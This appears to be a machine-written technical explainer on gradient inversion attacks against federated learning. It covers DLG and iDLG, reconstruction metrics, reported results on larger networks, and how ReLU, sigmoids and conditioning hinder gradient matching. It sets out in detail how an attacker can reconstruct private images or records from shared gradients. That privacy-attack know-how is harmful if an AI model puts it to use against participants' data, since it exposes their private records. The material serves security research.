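# Gradient inversion on large neural networks: why early attacks fail and how later methods handle gradient matching

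## Gradient inversion and the gradient-matching objective

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from a gradient. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on its weights, numbers that training adjusts gradually until the output is good. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, a list of how strongly the network's error responds to each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In some kinds of training, several parties keep their data private and share only gradients, on the assumption that gradients reveal little about the data. An attacker takes one of these gradients and the network it came from, and tries to reconstruct the photograph, sentence or medical record that produced it.

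### What a gradient contains

Suppose a hospital uses two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to predict how many days a patient will stay. Its model multiplies each measurement by a weight, then adds the two products and a constant, the bias. The weights are currently 1 and 2, and the bias is 0. A patient with measurements 3 and 1 stayed 4 days, but the model predicts 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, one day too many.

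The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is half the squared error. Its derivative with respect to the first weight is the error times the first measurement, 1 × 3 = 3. For the second weight it is 1 × 1 = 1, and for the bias it is the error, 1. The gradient is therefore (3, 1, 1). If the hospital subtracts a twentieth of the gradient from the weights and bias, the prediction for this patient falls from 5 to 4.45, closer to the true value.

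That gradient contains the patient's measurements, multiplied by the error. Dividing its first two entries by the third gives the measurements, 3 and 1. The same division works on any fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, as long as the layer has a bias. Image networks rarely begin with such a layer, so the best-known early attacks searched for the input instead.

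### Why participants share gradients

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google with phones in mind. Phones hold photographs and typed text that would make good training data, but much of it is private and there is a lot of it. In their scheme a central server sends the current weights $\theta_t$ to a selection of participants. Participant $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over its own $n_k$ examples and sends back only that. The server then averages the gradients, counting each participant in proportion to its data, and takes one step of size $\eta$:

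$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

This version is called federated SGD. In federated averaging, the variant McMahan and colleagues recommended, each participant takes several steps on its own data and returns the changed weights, which cuts the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. An attacker can work back to the data much more easily from a single gradient than from the sum of many steps.

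The privacy case for federated learning rested on data minimisation, since an update contains only what the server needs to improve the model, and the server can discard it after use. McMahan and colleagues also pointed out that an update can never hold more information than the data it came from. This is a weak guarantee, because an update could still hold just as much. They noted that if a model's input is a list of which words a user typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly those words. For a dense image network, they expected the sum of many gradients to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible".

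*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the shared weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project ended without an extension. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the specific risks are properly assessed. The pilot used tabular records, but most of the evidence on gradient inversion concerns images, so it is hard to say how well founded the authority's concern was.

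### What the attacker knows

Most of this research assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the training protocol but analyses everything the server receives. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) specify that the attacker may store and process each participant's update separately, but may not change the model's architecture to suit the attack or send out weights that differ from those produced by training.

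Even so, the attacker lacks only the input and its label. The server sent out the model, so the attacker knows its structure, all its weights and the loss function, and also has the gradient. The attacker does not have to be a server. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) includes training without a central server, where participants pass gradients to their neighbours and any neighbour can be the attacker.

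Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of many participants' gradients. This makes gradient inversion harder because the attacker has to separate several people's data, although *Learning to Invert* (2022) cites attacks that worked despite it.

Geiping and colleagues note that without the ban on tampering, the server could put a fully connected layer at the front of the model, which would make reconstruction nearly trivial. Valadi and colleagues add that participants can detect such changes by inspecting the model they receive. Inspection would not reveal an honest-but-curious attacker, who leaves the model unaltered.

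### The matching objective

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x, y)$ for the loss on input $x$ with label $y$, and $g^*$ for the gradient that the participant computed on its real data. The attacker looks for the pair whose gradient lies closest to the one that arrived:

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\; \left\| \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(x, y) - g^* \right\|^2$$

The right-hand gradient is fixed, and the attacker can compute the left-hand one for any guess using only the model. In gradient matching, the attacker adjusts the data while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. Valadi and colleagues observe that the core of this procedure has hardly changed since 2019. Later attacks mostly replace the squared distance with another measure or add a term that favours natural-looking images.

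The hospital's patient can illustrate the search. The attacker knows the weights 1 and 2, the bias 0 and the patient's gradient (3, 1, 1), and guesses measurements of 1 and 1 and a stay of 2 days. For that guess, the model predicts 3, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1, 1). The squared distance to the real gradient is 4. The derivatives of this distance with respect to the three guessed numbers are −8, −8 and 4. Subtracting a hundredth of each derivative changes the guess to 1.08, 1.08 and 1.96, which reduces the squared distance to about 2.84.

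This is progress, but the second measurement, which was already right, has moved away from its true value, and so has the length of stay, which should be 4. The attacker can measure only the distance between the gradients, not the distance between the guess and the real patient. Gradient matching works when the first distance is a good guide to the second. In this toy model only one patient fits the gradient exactly, so a search that brings the gradient distance to zero has found the right answer. For a large network, the objective itself guarantees neither that an exact match is the right answer nor that the search will reach zero.

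### Deep Leakage from Gradients, step by step

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) turned the objective into an algorithm, usually called DLG. For a single example, it works as follows.

1. The attacker fills a dummy input $x'$, the same shape as a real one, with random numbers from a normal distribution, and does the same for a dummy label $y'$. A label is a category and cannot change by small amounts, so $y'$ is a vector with one number per class, which a softmax function turns into positive values that add up to 1.
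2. The attacker runs the dummy pair through the shared model and computes the dummy gradient exactly as a participant would.
3. The attacker computes $D$, the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the real one, over all the weights.
4. The attacker differentiates $D$ with respect to $x'$ and $y'$ and moves both so as to reduce it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, for 1,200 iterations in the image experiments, and the final dummy pair is the reconstruction.

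For the update in step 4, Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that takes account of curvature. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of $D$ at the current point. Newton's method also uses the full table of second derivatives of $D$, which allows much better steps, but that table has over 9 million entries for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 23 billion for a 224 × 224 one. L-BFGS avoids building the table by estimating the curvature from its recent steps (up to 100 in DLG) and how the slope changed along each.

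Zhu and colleagues found that updating a whole dummy batch at once converged too slowly. The gradient of a batch is an average, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so a batch of $N$ examples has $N!$ equally good arrangements. They suspected that these arrangements pulled the optimiser in different directions, so they had it update one example at a time instead.

Step 4 is where the mathematics becomes delicate. The distance $D$ depends on the dummy input only through the dummy gradient, which is already a derivative. Differentiating it again gives second derivatives, taken once with respect to a weight and once with respect to an input value. With $g(x')$ for the dummy gradient and $g^*$ for the real one, the chain rule gives

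$$\nabla_{x'} D = 2\, J^{\top}\,\big(g(x') - g^*\big), \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_\theta}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial x'_j}$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the gradient with respect to the input. Its entry $(i, j)$ is the rate at which gradient entry $i$ changes as input value $j$ changes. In the hospital example, the first gradient entry is the error times $x_1$. The error also depends on $x_1$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ has two parts, which is where the −8 came from.

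Software never has to write out $J$ in full. It makes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss, a backward pass to get the dummy gradient, and a second backward pass through the first to get the derivative of $D$. This works only if the second derivatives exist and carry some useful signal. DLG assumes a twice-differentiable model, which is why Zhu and colleagues altered the networks they attacked. L-BFGS also approximates the curvature of $D$, which involves third derivatives of the loss. Geiping and colleagues point out that these are difficult to approximate for networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero), because their higher derivatives are discontinuous.

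### Reading off the label

DLG searches for the input and the label together, and it often gets the label wrong. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that an attack on a single example doesn't need to search for the label.

Their argument applies to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The network produces one raw score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The derivative of the loss with respect to score $i$ is $p_i - 1$ if $i$ is the true class and $p_i$ otherwise. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the derivative is negative for the true class and positive for every other class.

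The server receives the gradient of the last layer's weights rather than these derivatives. The weights that feed score $i$ form one row of that layer, and the gradient of the row is the derivative for score $i$ times the activations entering the layer, which are the same for every row. Say there are three classes with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the first class is the true one, and the activations are 2 and 0.5. The derivatives are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, so the gradient rows are (−1.6, −0.4), (1.4, 0.35) and (0.2, 0.05). When activations cannot be negative, as with ReLU or sigmoid units, the true class's row is the one with negative entries. When activations can be negative, the true class's row is the one that points in the opposite direction to all the others.

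Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with DLG over 1,000 runs, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, with random weights. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs of objects) and LFW (photographs of faces).

| Dataset | Classes | DLG label accuracy | iDLG label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 89.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.3% | 100% |
| LFW | 5,749 | 79.1% | 100% |

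iDLG's 100% accuracy in recovering labels follows from the algebra, so it doesn't depend on the architecture or on how far training has gone. Once the label is fixed, only the input has to be optimized, which makes the search faster. On one LFW face, iDLG needed 90 iterations to reach roughly the same result that DLG reached in 200.

The rule needs the gradient of a single example. In a batch, each row is an average over examples, so positive contributions from the rest can outweigh a negative contribution from one. Other researchers have extended label recovery to batches under extra assumptions, such as that no label repeats. Recovering the label first has since become routine. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) make it the first step of their general matching algorithm, on the grounds that optimising input and label together is hard.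 Many later experiments simply give the attacker the correct label.

### Measuring a reconstruction

To say how good a reconstruction is, researchers compare it with the original, which they have and a real attacker does not. The commonest measure is peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of the two images and puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

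$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for ordinary images. A higher PSNR is better, and identical images have infinite PSNR. At 30 dB the typical pixel is off by about 3% of the full range, which is near the low end for ordinary compressed photographs. At 20 dB it is off by 10%, and the picture is visibly degraded but often easy to recognise. At 10 dB it is off by about 32%. A flat grey square can score higher than that, about 12 dB, against a photograph of ordinary contrast.

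PSNR weights errors equally across all pixels. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced structural similarity, or SSIM, to match human vision more closely. SSIM compares small patches of the two images on average brightness, on contrast, and on the pattern that remains after correcting for both, then combines the results and averages over the image. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, all with the same mean squared error and so the same PSNR, about 25 dB. The version with uniformly shifted brightness scored 0.99 on SSIM, the blurred one 0.71 and the heavily compressed one 0.69.

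Neither number measures privacy. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one, even though their average PSNR was lower (13.95 dB against 19.83 dB). Conversely, *Beyond Gradients* (2022) shows a reconstructed face that scores 21.1 dB but has no facial features, so a viewer might guess age and gender but little else.

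Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested the mismatch more systematically. They attacked 14 classifiers on CIFAR-100 and had five people judge whether each reconstruction was recognisable. They then ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, according to the judges and according to each metric. The SSIM ranking had a correlation of only 0.29 with the judges' ranking, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A gap of a few decibels between two attacks is therefore weak evidence about which exposes more.

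## What the early attacks achieved, and where they broke down

Geiping and colleagues recount that, before DLG, researchers had proved that an attacker can recover the input to a single neuron or linear layer. Another group had reconstructed single images from a four-layer convolutional network (one whose layers slide small filters across the image), using the same squared distance and optimiser as DLG. In DLG, Zhu, Liu and Han also recovered the label and attacked small batches. Their reconstructions were very good, but they had altered the networks to suit the attack.

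### The conditions behind DLG's results

Zhu and colleagues attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-100, LFW and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, DLG's reconstructions had a mean squared error below 0.03 on all four datasets. An earlier method based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic images, had an error above 0.2. An error of 0.03 corresponds to a PSNR of about 15 dB, and 0.2 to about 7 dB.

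The comparison slightly favors DLG because the GAN was used for a different task, which was to take a class label and generate an image typical of that class. On SVHN it produced a legible 9 that was not the 9 in the training image, and it worked well only on MNIST. DLG recovered the training images themselves, almost pixel for pixel in the published examples. In these experiments, the recovered images also got closer to the training images as their gradients got closer, as gradient matching requires.

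Zhu and colleagues made two changes to the network that helped their attack, DLG. They replaced its ReLU units with sigmoids, smooth functions that map any number to a value between 0 and 1, and they removed strides. A convolutional layer with a stride of 2 applies its filters only at every second position in each direction, so its output has a quarter as many positions. Zhu and colleagues justified both changes by saying that DLG needs a twice-differentiable model. This reason applies only to the sigmoids, because a convolution with a stride is still linear and therefore smooth. Removing strides helps by keeping the layers at full resolution. Geiping and colleagues list it among the modifications that make recovery easier, along with smooth activations and a large fully connected layer.

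Zhu and colleagues tested DLG only on random weights, which they presented as the more general choice. They argued that an attacker could use DLG at any point in training, because the algorithm makes no assumption about how far training has gone. Trained weights turned out to be much harder to attack.

The images were small, mostly 32 × 32 pixels, and Zhu and colleagues reported that DLG worked only up to a resolution of 64 × 64 and a batch size of 8. They suggested larger batches and higher resolutions as defences, reasoning that both give the attacker more unknowns to solve for.

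DLG also needed a nearly intact gradient. It still worked when Zhu and colleagues set up to about 20% of the gradient's entries to zero, starting with the smallest, but beyond that the recovered images were unrecognisable. Systems that compress gradients to save bandwidth can discard more than 99% of the entries without losing accuracy, so they would block DLG as a side effect. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 also stopped the attack, but it cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%.

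It is unclear how large a network DLG inverted. Zhu and colleagues write that they ran the image experiments on ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, but Geiping and colleagues describe the attacked model as a four-layer network and write that the discussion of deeper architectures offers "no tangible results". The four-layer network is the safer assumption because Geiping and colleagues rebuilt it from Zhu and colleagues' published code and reproduced the near-perfect reconstructions on it.

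Even under these conditions, DLG was unreliable, partly because it often got the label wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that supplying the correct label raised the share of accurate reconstructions on all three datasets they tried, with the largest increase on LFW.

### The same search on a larger network

Geiping and colleagues tested how far these results carry over. They attacked each of the first 100 images of the CIFAR-10 validation set (32 × 32 photographs in ten classes) separately, using L-BFGS to minimise the squared distance between gradients. The targets were the small sigmoid network from the DLG code and ResNet20-4, a 20-layer network with four times the usual number of filters per layer. They attacked each network with random weights and again after training.

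| Network | Weights | Mean PSNR | Standard deviation | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network | Untrained | 46.25 dB | 12.66 dB | 0.5% |
| Small sigmoid network | Trained | 13.24 dB | 5.44 dB | 22% |
| ResNet20-4 | Untrained | 10.29 dB | 5.38 dB | 31% |
| ResNet20-4 | Trained | 6.90 dB | 2.80 dB | 45% |

The last column converts the mean PSNR into an error as a share of the full pixel range. At 46 dB, a viewer could not tell the reconstruction from the original. The other three scores are close to or below the roughly 12 dB that a flat grey square can achieve, so the attacker would have done about as well without the gradient.

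The set-up was fairly favorable to the attack. L-BFGS often fails from a bad starting point, so Geiping and colleagues restarted it from different random inputs, 16 times on the small network and 8 times on the ResNet. They also assumed the label was known. But they ran only 300 iterations, compared with 1,200 for Zhu and colleagues, and used a much smaller step size. The baseline is therefore similar to DLG but not identical. The large standard deviation in the top row means that even in the easiest setting, some images were reconstructed far worse than others.

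The top two rows use the same small, smooth network with different weights, yet reconstruction quality drops by 33 dB, so neither size nor ReLU can explain the loss. Training makes the gradients of most images much smaller, because the network already classifies those images well, and this leaves an attacker with less information about them. Some still survives, since the attack that Geiping and colleagues proposed scored about 18 dB on the same trained network.

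The loss between the two untrained networks is 36 dB, so training can't be the whole explanation either. The ResNet is deeper and wider, uses strides, and has ReLU units instead of sigmoids. It also has batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by the mean and variance of the current batch, and shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Any of these differences could be responsible, alone or in combination.

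Training the ResNet lowers the score by only another 3.4 dB because the untrained score was already below that of a grey square and had little room to fall. The small drop is therefore not evidence that training matters less for large networks.

The table shows that the early attack fails on an ordinary image classifier, but it does not isolate the cause. To find it, researchers would have to change one property at a time, for example by attacking a deep network with smooth activations or a small one with ReLU units.

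### Results from other groups

Other groups have rerun DLG on larger networks with much the same outcome. *Theory-Oriented Deep Leakage from Gradients via Linear Equation Solver* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on eight deep convolutional networks, averaging ten runs per case and running each search until its objective settled. For a single 224 × 224 photograph from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, DLG's PSNR was 3.4 dB on ResNet-18, 3.3 dB on GoogLeNet and 6.7 dB on VGG-11. PSNR was between 2.4 and 6.8 dB on seven of the eight networks. For the eighth, AlexNet, the reported PSNR and mean squared error are inconsistent.

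Pan and colleagues count any reconstruction above 6 dB as partly recognisable, with mostly correct colours, which is a low bar. The attack did better on photographs of skin lesions, reaching 16.5 dB on DenseNet. These photographs often show mostly plain skin, so even a smooth blur may score well.

Two results suggest that the search barely moved from its starting point on some of these networks. DLG's scores on ShuffleNet and MobileNet, two quite different architectures, are identical to three decimal places in all three single-image tests. This would happen if both searches stayed close to the same starting noise, although a copying error could also explain it. Supplying the correct label also didn't help much on ResNet-18, where DLG never found the label and the version that first reads it off scored 3.1 dB.

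DLG can also fail on small networks. Pan and colleagues tested it on a version of LeNet with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of a layer's output. DLG scored 5.0 dB on a single CIFAR-10 image, compared with 46 dB on the small sigmoid network in Geiping and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in code, stopping rule and image scaling, so the gap is only a rough guide.

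*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) adapted the published DLG code to a trained ResNet-50 and batches of eight ImageNet images, and found that the reconstructions were barely closer to the originals than the random noise from which the search began. PSNR rose from 9.96 dB for the noise to 10.25 dB for the finished reconstructions, and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference on which lower is better, fell from 1.351 to 1.319. Yin and colleagues attributed the failure to the joint search for image and label, which "struggles to converge on ImageNet", but Pan and colleagues' results with known labels suggest that the joint search is at most part of the problem.

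In the *FEDLAD* benchmark of gradient-inversion attacks, Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2024) attacked a LeNet every 500 steps over 10,000 steps of training. With batches of eight CIFAR-10 images, DLG averaged a PSNR of 9.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.205, and was weak at every stage of training. But each attack ran for only 50 iterations. The attack of Geiping and colleagues, which normally runs for thousands, scored even lower than DLG at 5.8 dB, so the short run probably explains some of the failure.

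These experiments used older networks, but newer designs have not made inversion easier. In 2025 Valadi and colleagues found that modern ImageNet classifiers largely resisted inversion even when the gradient came from a single image and the attacker knew its label.

### Candidate causes

A shortage of equations does not obviously explain these failures. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 unknown values, and image classifiers usually have many more weights than that, with one gradient entry per weight. Geiping and colleagues conclude that when weights outnumber pixels, the difficulty comes from the nonlinearity and conditioning of the map from input to gradient. The other evidence also points to an unsuitable optimiser and lost information.

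The gradient is a nonlinear function of the input, so the squared distance between gradients can have many local minima, some of them at the wrong image. If the gradient changed in proportion to the input, the squared distance would be convex, and any reasonable optimiser would reach the minimum. The sensitivity of L-BFGS to its starting point fits this explanation.

Bad conditioning can make the search fail even when it is close to the right image. The gradient may be very sensitive to some changes in the image and hardly sensitive to others. The optimiser then quickly corrects the parts of the image that affect the gradient most and leaves the rest close to the initial noise. In principle the gradient still contains the missing detail, but recovering it may take an impractical number of steps or more numerical precision than the attacker has.

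An attack can fail with one optimiser on a problem that another would solve. L-BFGS is a plausible cause of failure because its curvature estimates are unreliable with ReLU units. The best evidence that the choice of optimiser matters is an experiment in which Geiping and colleagues changed only the optimiser of their own attack. On an untrained convolutional network with ReLU units, the attack scored 19.36 dB with Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable, and −2.40 dB with L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent scored −2.34 dB, so the problem isn't specific to L-BFGS.

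The most serious possibility for an attacker is that the gradient has lost information about the image. If two images produce the same gradient, no optimiser can tell them apart, and only outside knowledge about what images look like can help. Yin and colleagues attribute such losses to nonlinearity and pooling layers, while Pan and colleagues point to training. Pan's group trained three networks for ten epochs (passes through the data) and attacked them at the start of each one. Reconstruction quality tended to decline as training went on, roughly in step with the share of gradient entries larger than 10⁻⁷. A zero entry still gives the attacker some information, but usually much less than one that varies with the image.

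These explanations lead to different predictions. If the optimiser is the problem, a better one should recover the image from the same gradient without extra knowledge, and the 22 dB gap between Adam and L-BFGS shows that this is at least partly true. If the information is gone, reconstruction quality should have the same upper limit for every attack. The causes can act together, and a single design choice can contribute to several. For example, ReLU units make the map from input to gradient nonlinear, disrupt the curvature estimates of L-BFGS, and set some gradient entries to exactly zero.

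## What nonlinearity does to gradient matching

If the gradient were a linear function of the input, gradient matching would be easy. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest such case, where the loss is the product of the input and the weights, $L = x^\top\theta$. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $x$, so the participant would be sending the server the private data. If an attacker ran the search anyway, it would minimise the squared distance between the guess and the data. That function is a round bowl, so gradient descent with a small enough step reaches its single lowest point from any start.

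That loss has no minimum, so nobody trains with it. A useful loss compares a prediction with a label, and this alone makes the gradient nonlinear. The hospital model has no activation functions, but its gradient entries still contain squares and products of measurements. A deep network adds activations, normalisation layers and many more products.

### The curvature of the matching loss

As before, $g(x)$ is the gradient of a candidate input $x$, and $g^*$ is the observed one. The residual $r_i = g_i(x) - g^*_i$ is the mismatch in entry $i$. Half the squared distance between the gradients is

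$$F(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_i r_i^2$$

The half removes the factor of 2 from the slope, which is now $J^\top r$, with $J$ the Jacobian as before. Both $J$ and $r$ depend on $x$, so differentiating again with the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2 F = J^\top J + \sum_i r_i\, \nabla^2 g_i$$

(Zhang and colleagues swap the rows and columns of the Jacobian, so their formulas have $JJ^\top$ where this one has $J^\top J$.)

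The term $J^\top J$ never adds negative curvature. A small change $v$ in the image changes the gradient by about $Jv$, and the term's curvature along $v$ is $\|Jv\|^2$. If $g$ is linear, its second derivatives are zero, so $J^\top J$ is the whole curvature. The curvature is then the same everywhere and never negative, so $F$ is convex.

For a nonlinear $g$, the sum over residuals can be positive or negative. Where it is negative enough to outweigh $J^\top J$ in some direction, $F$ curves downwards in that direction and the problem is not convex. At the true image every residual is zero, so the sum vanishes and $F$ curves upwards or is flat in every direction. Further away $F$ can curve downwards, and DLG starts from random noise, where the residuals can be large.

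Each $g_i$ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to one weight, so $\nabla^2 g_i$ consists of third derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to that weight and twice with respect to input values. L-BFGS has to approximate these third derivatives.

*A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) derives a convergence guarantee for this kind of search from the standard theorem for gradient descent. The guarantee assumes that the objective is convex and that its slope changes at a limited rate, so it leaves out the non-convexity that makes the search difficult. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) describe their matching objectives as highly non-convex. The value their search reaches depends on where it starts, so they recommend random starting points and, where possible, several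 restarts.

### One ReLU unit

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the problem. Its output is $a \cdot \text{ReLU}(wx + b)$, and its training loss is half the squared output. The weights are $a = w = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the true input is $x = 1$.

For positive $x$ the output is $x$, and the derivatives with respect to $a$, $w$ and $b$ are $x^2$, $x^2$ and $x$. The participant therefore sends $(1, 1, 1)$, and the matching loss (the full squared distance) for a positive guess is

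$$2(x^2 - 1)^2 + (x - 1)^2$$

For negative $x$ the unit is off, the gradient is $(0, 0, 0)$, and the matching loss is 3 everywhere.

| Guess | Gradient | Matching loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.01, 0.01, 0.1) | 2.77 | −2.59 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.375 | −4 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (9, 9, 3) | 132 | 196 |

A search that starts at a negative number never moves, because the slope there is exactly zero. If starting points were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, half the searches would fail, but restarts would quickly solve the problem. A completely flat start is unlikely in a real network, because a random start switches off only some of the units and the others still provide a slope.

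The slope also varies widely on the positive side. It is 196 at $x = 3$ and −2 just above zero, so no single step size works well at both points. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent goes from 3 to 1.04 in one step and then settles at 1. With a step size of 0.02, it goes from 3 to −0.92, where the loss is flat, and stays there.

Using curvature does not always help. The second derivative of the matching loss is $24x^2 - 6$, which is negative between −0.5 and 0.5. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so negative curvature reverses the step. From a guess of 0.4, it moves 1.8 to the left, away from the answer, and ends at −1.4.

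All of these failures come from the search. The gradient $(1, 1, 1)$ is enough to recover the input, since dividing its second entry by its third gives $x = 1$. If the true input had been negative, the gradient would have been zero and every negative guess would have matched it, so no search could have identified the input.

### Why L-BFGS suffers with ReLU

At zero, the slope of this matching loss jumps from 0 to −2. L-BFGS estimates curvature by dividing the change in slope along a step by the step's length. The estimate is about −103 for a step from −0.01 to 0.01, and about −1,000 for a step from −0.001 to 0.001. The true curvature is 0 on one side of zero and −6 on the other, so the estimate depends mostly on the step's length.

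Standard L-BFGS implementations discard negative curvature estimates. But a jump in the gradient can also produce a large positive estimate, and L-BFGS then takes tiny steps where it could safely take long ones. Each unit in a deep ReLU network has a boundary where it switches on or off, and crossing any of these boundaries can change the curvature abruptly. Because DLG keeps up to 100 past steps, estimates from one side of a boundary continue to affect steps on the other.

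The matching loss itself can also jump. Suppose the one-unit network has a target of 3 and its training loss is half the squared difference between the output and 3. The true input is still 1. The matching loss is now 12 for every negative guess and drops to 9 as the guess passes zero. Differentiation misses this drop because the second derivative of ReLU is zero on both sides of the kink and has an infinitely narrow spike at the kink itself. PyTorch, the software behind DLG, uses a fixed convention at the kink, so the search can always compute a slope. According to *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026), this convention keeps gradient matching well defined in practice.

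Networks trained to satisfy physical equations, called *physics-informed* networks, run into the same gap. In *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025), automatic differentiation gave inaccurate gradients for a ReLU network. Estimating the gradients by changing the weights slightly and recomputing the loss fixed the failure on the test problem, but the loss was still extremely noisy. Replacing ReLU with its square, which has no kink, removed the noise. This is only an analogy for gradient inversion, since training adjusts weights and an attacker adjusts an image, but both depend on a derivative that the software gets wrong.

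### Why sigmoids do not solve the problem

Zhu and colleagues avoided the kinks by using sigmoids, although they called twice-differentiability a mild assumption that most modern networks satisfy.

Sigmoids are smooth, but they saturate, with outputs that flatten out towards 0 for large negative inputs and towards 1 for large positive ones. The slope is at most 0.25, at an input of 0, and falls to about 0.007 at an input of 5. The backward pass multiplies the error by one such slope at every layer, so after ten layers without skip connections the product of the slopes is at most $0.25^{10}$, or about $10^{-6}$. The backward pass also multiplies the error by the weights, which can offset some of this shrinkage, but large weights push the units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid.

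The forward pass shrinks changes in the image in the same way. A layer's gradient is the product of its input activations and the error passed back to it. The activations have already passed through the earlier sigmoids, and the error has passed back through the later ones. Changes in the image therefore shrink at roughly all ten layers, whichever layer's gradient the attacker examines.

With four layers the same factor is about 0.004, which is small but manageable, and this may be part of why DLG did so well on a shallow sigmoid network. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, explains that ReLU suffers less from this shrinkage because its slope is always 0 or 1. An attacker who replaces ReLU with sigmoids therefore removes the kinks from the signal but makes it weaken with depth.

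Rounding can erase a weak signal. Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small object detector, and found that the matching objective differed by only about $10^{-10}$ between random noise and the true image. In single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, the attack produced a uniform image. In double precision, it recovered faint but visible structure. YOLOv8-nano uses SiLU, a smooth approximation of ReLU, so nearly flat objectives are not limited to networks with saturating sigmoids.

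### Conditioning

A matching loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others is hard to minimise, even if it is smooth and convex. The hospital model's matching loss has this problem even without an activation function.

Suppose the attacker knows how long the patient stayed and raises the guess for the first measurement by 2 while lowering the second by 1. The weights are 1 and 2, so the prediction and the error don't change. The first two gradient entries change only by the error times the change in each measurement, and the third doesn't change. The curvature of $F$ at the true input along this direction is the error squared, which is 1 for the original error of 1 day. If the patient had stayed 4.9 days, the error would be 0.1 days and the curvature 0.01. Along the direction that changes the prediction fastest, the curvature is 66 in the first case and 56 in the second.

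The better a model fits a patient's data, the harder that data is to reconstruct, because of the loss function rather than any activation. Zhang and colleagues reach the same result for a one-layer network. As the output approaches its target, the Jacobian approaches a rank-one matrix, which responds to changes in only one direction. This is one reason trained networks are harder to invert than untrained ones.

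Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula, the inversion influence function. Suppose that noise $\delta$ gets into the gradient, whether from a deliberate defence, compression or rounding. Near the true image, an error $\Delta$ in the reconstruction changes the gradient by about $J\Delta$. The attacker's best match is the $\Delta$ that brings $J\Delta$ as close as possible to $\delta$. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution gives the size of the reconstruction error:

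$$\|\Delta\| \approx \left\| (J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \delta \right\|$$

If each entry of $\delta$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, the expected squared error is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of $J^\top J$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^2 \approx \sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of $F$ along one of a set of perpendicular directions. For an image with two pixels, the expected squared error is 2 if the eigenvalues are 1 and 1. If they are 1 and 0.01, the error is 1 + 100 = 101, and nearly all of it is in the second direction.

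Without noise, the second case can still be solved, but slowly. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on $F$ corrects the first direction in one step but removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second direction per step, so it needs about 460 steps to remove 99% of it. L-BFGS takes longer steps in directions where it estimates that the curvature is low. That probably helped it reach 46 dB on the small sigmoid network, where the estimates were reliable.

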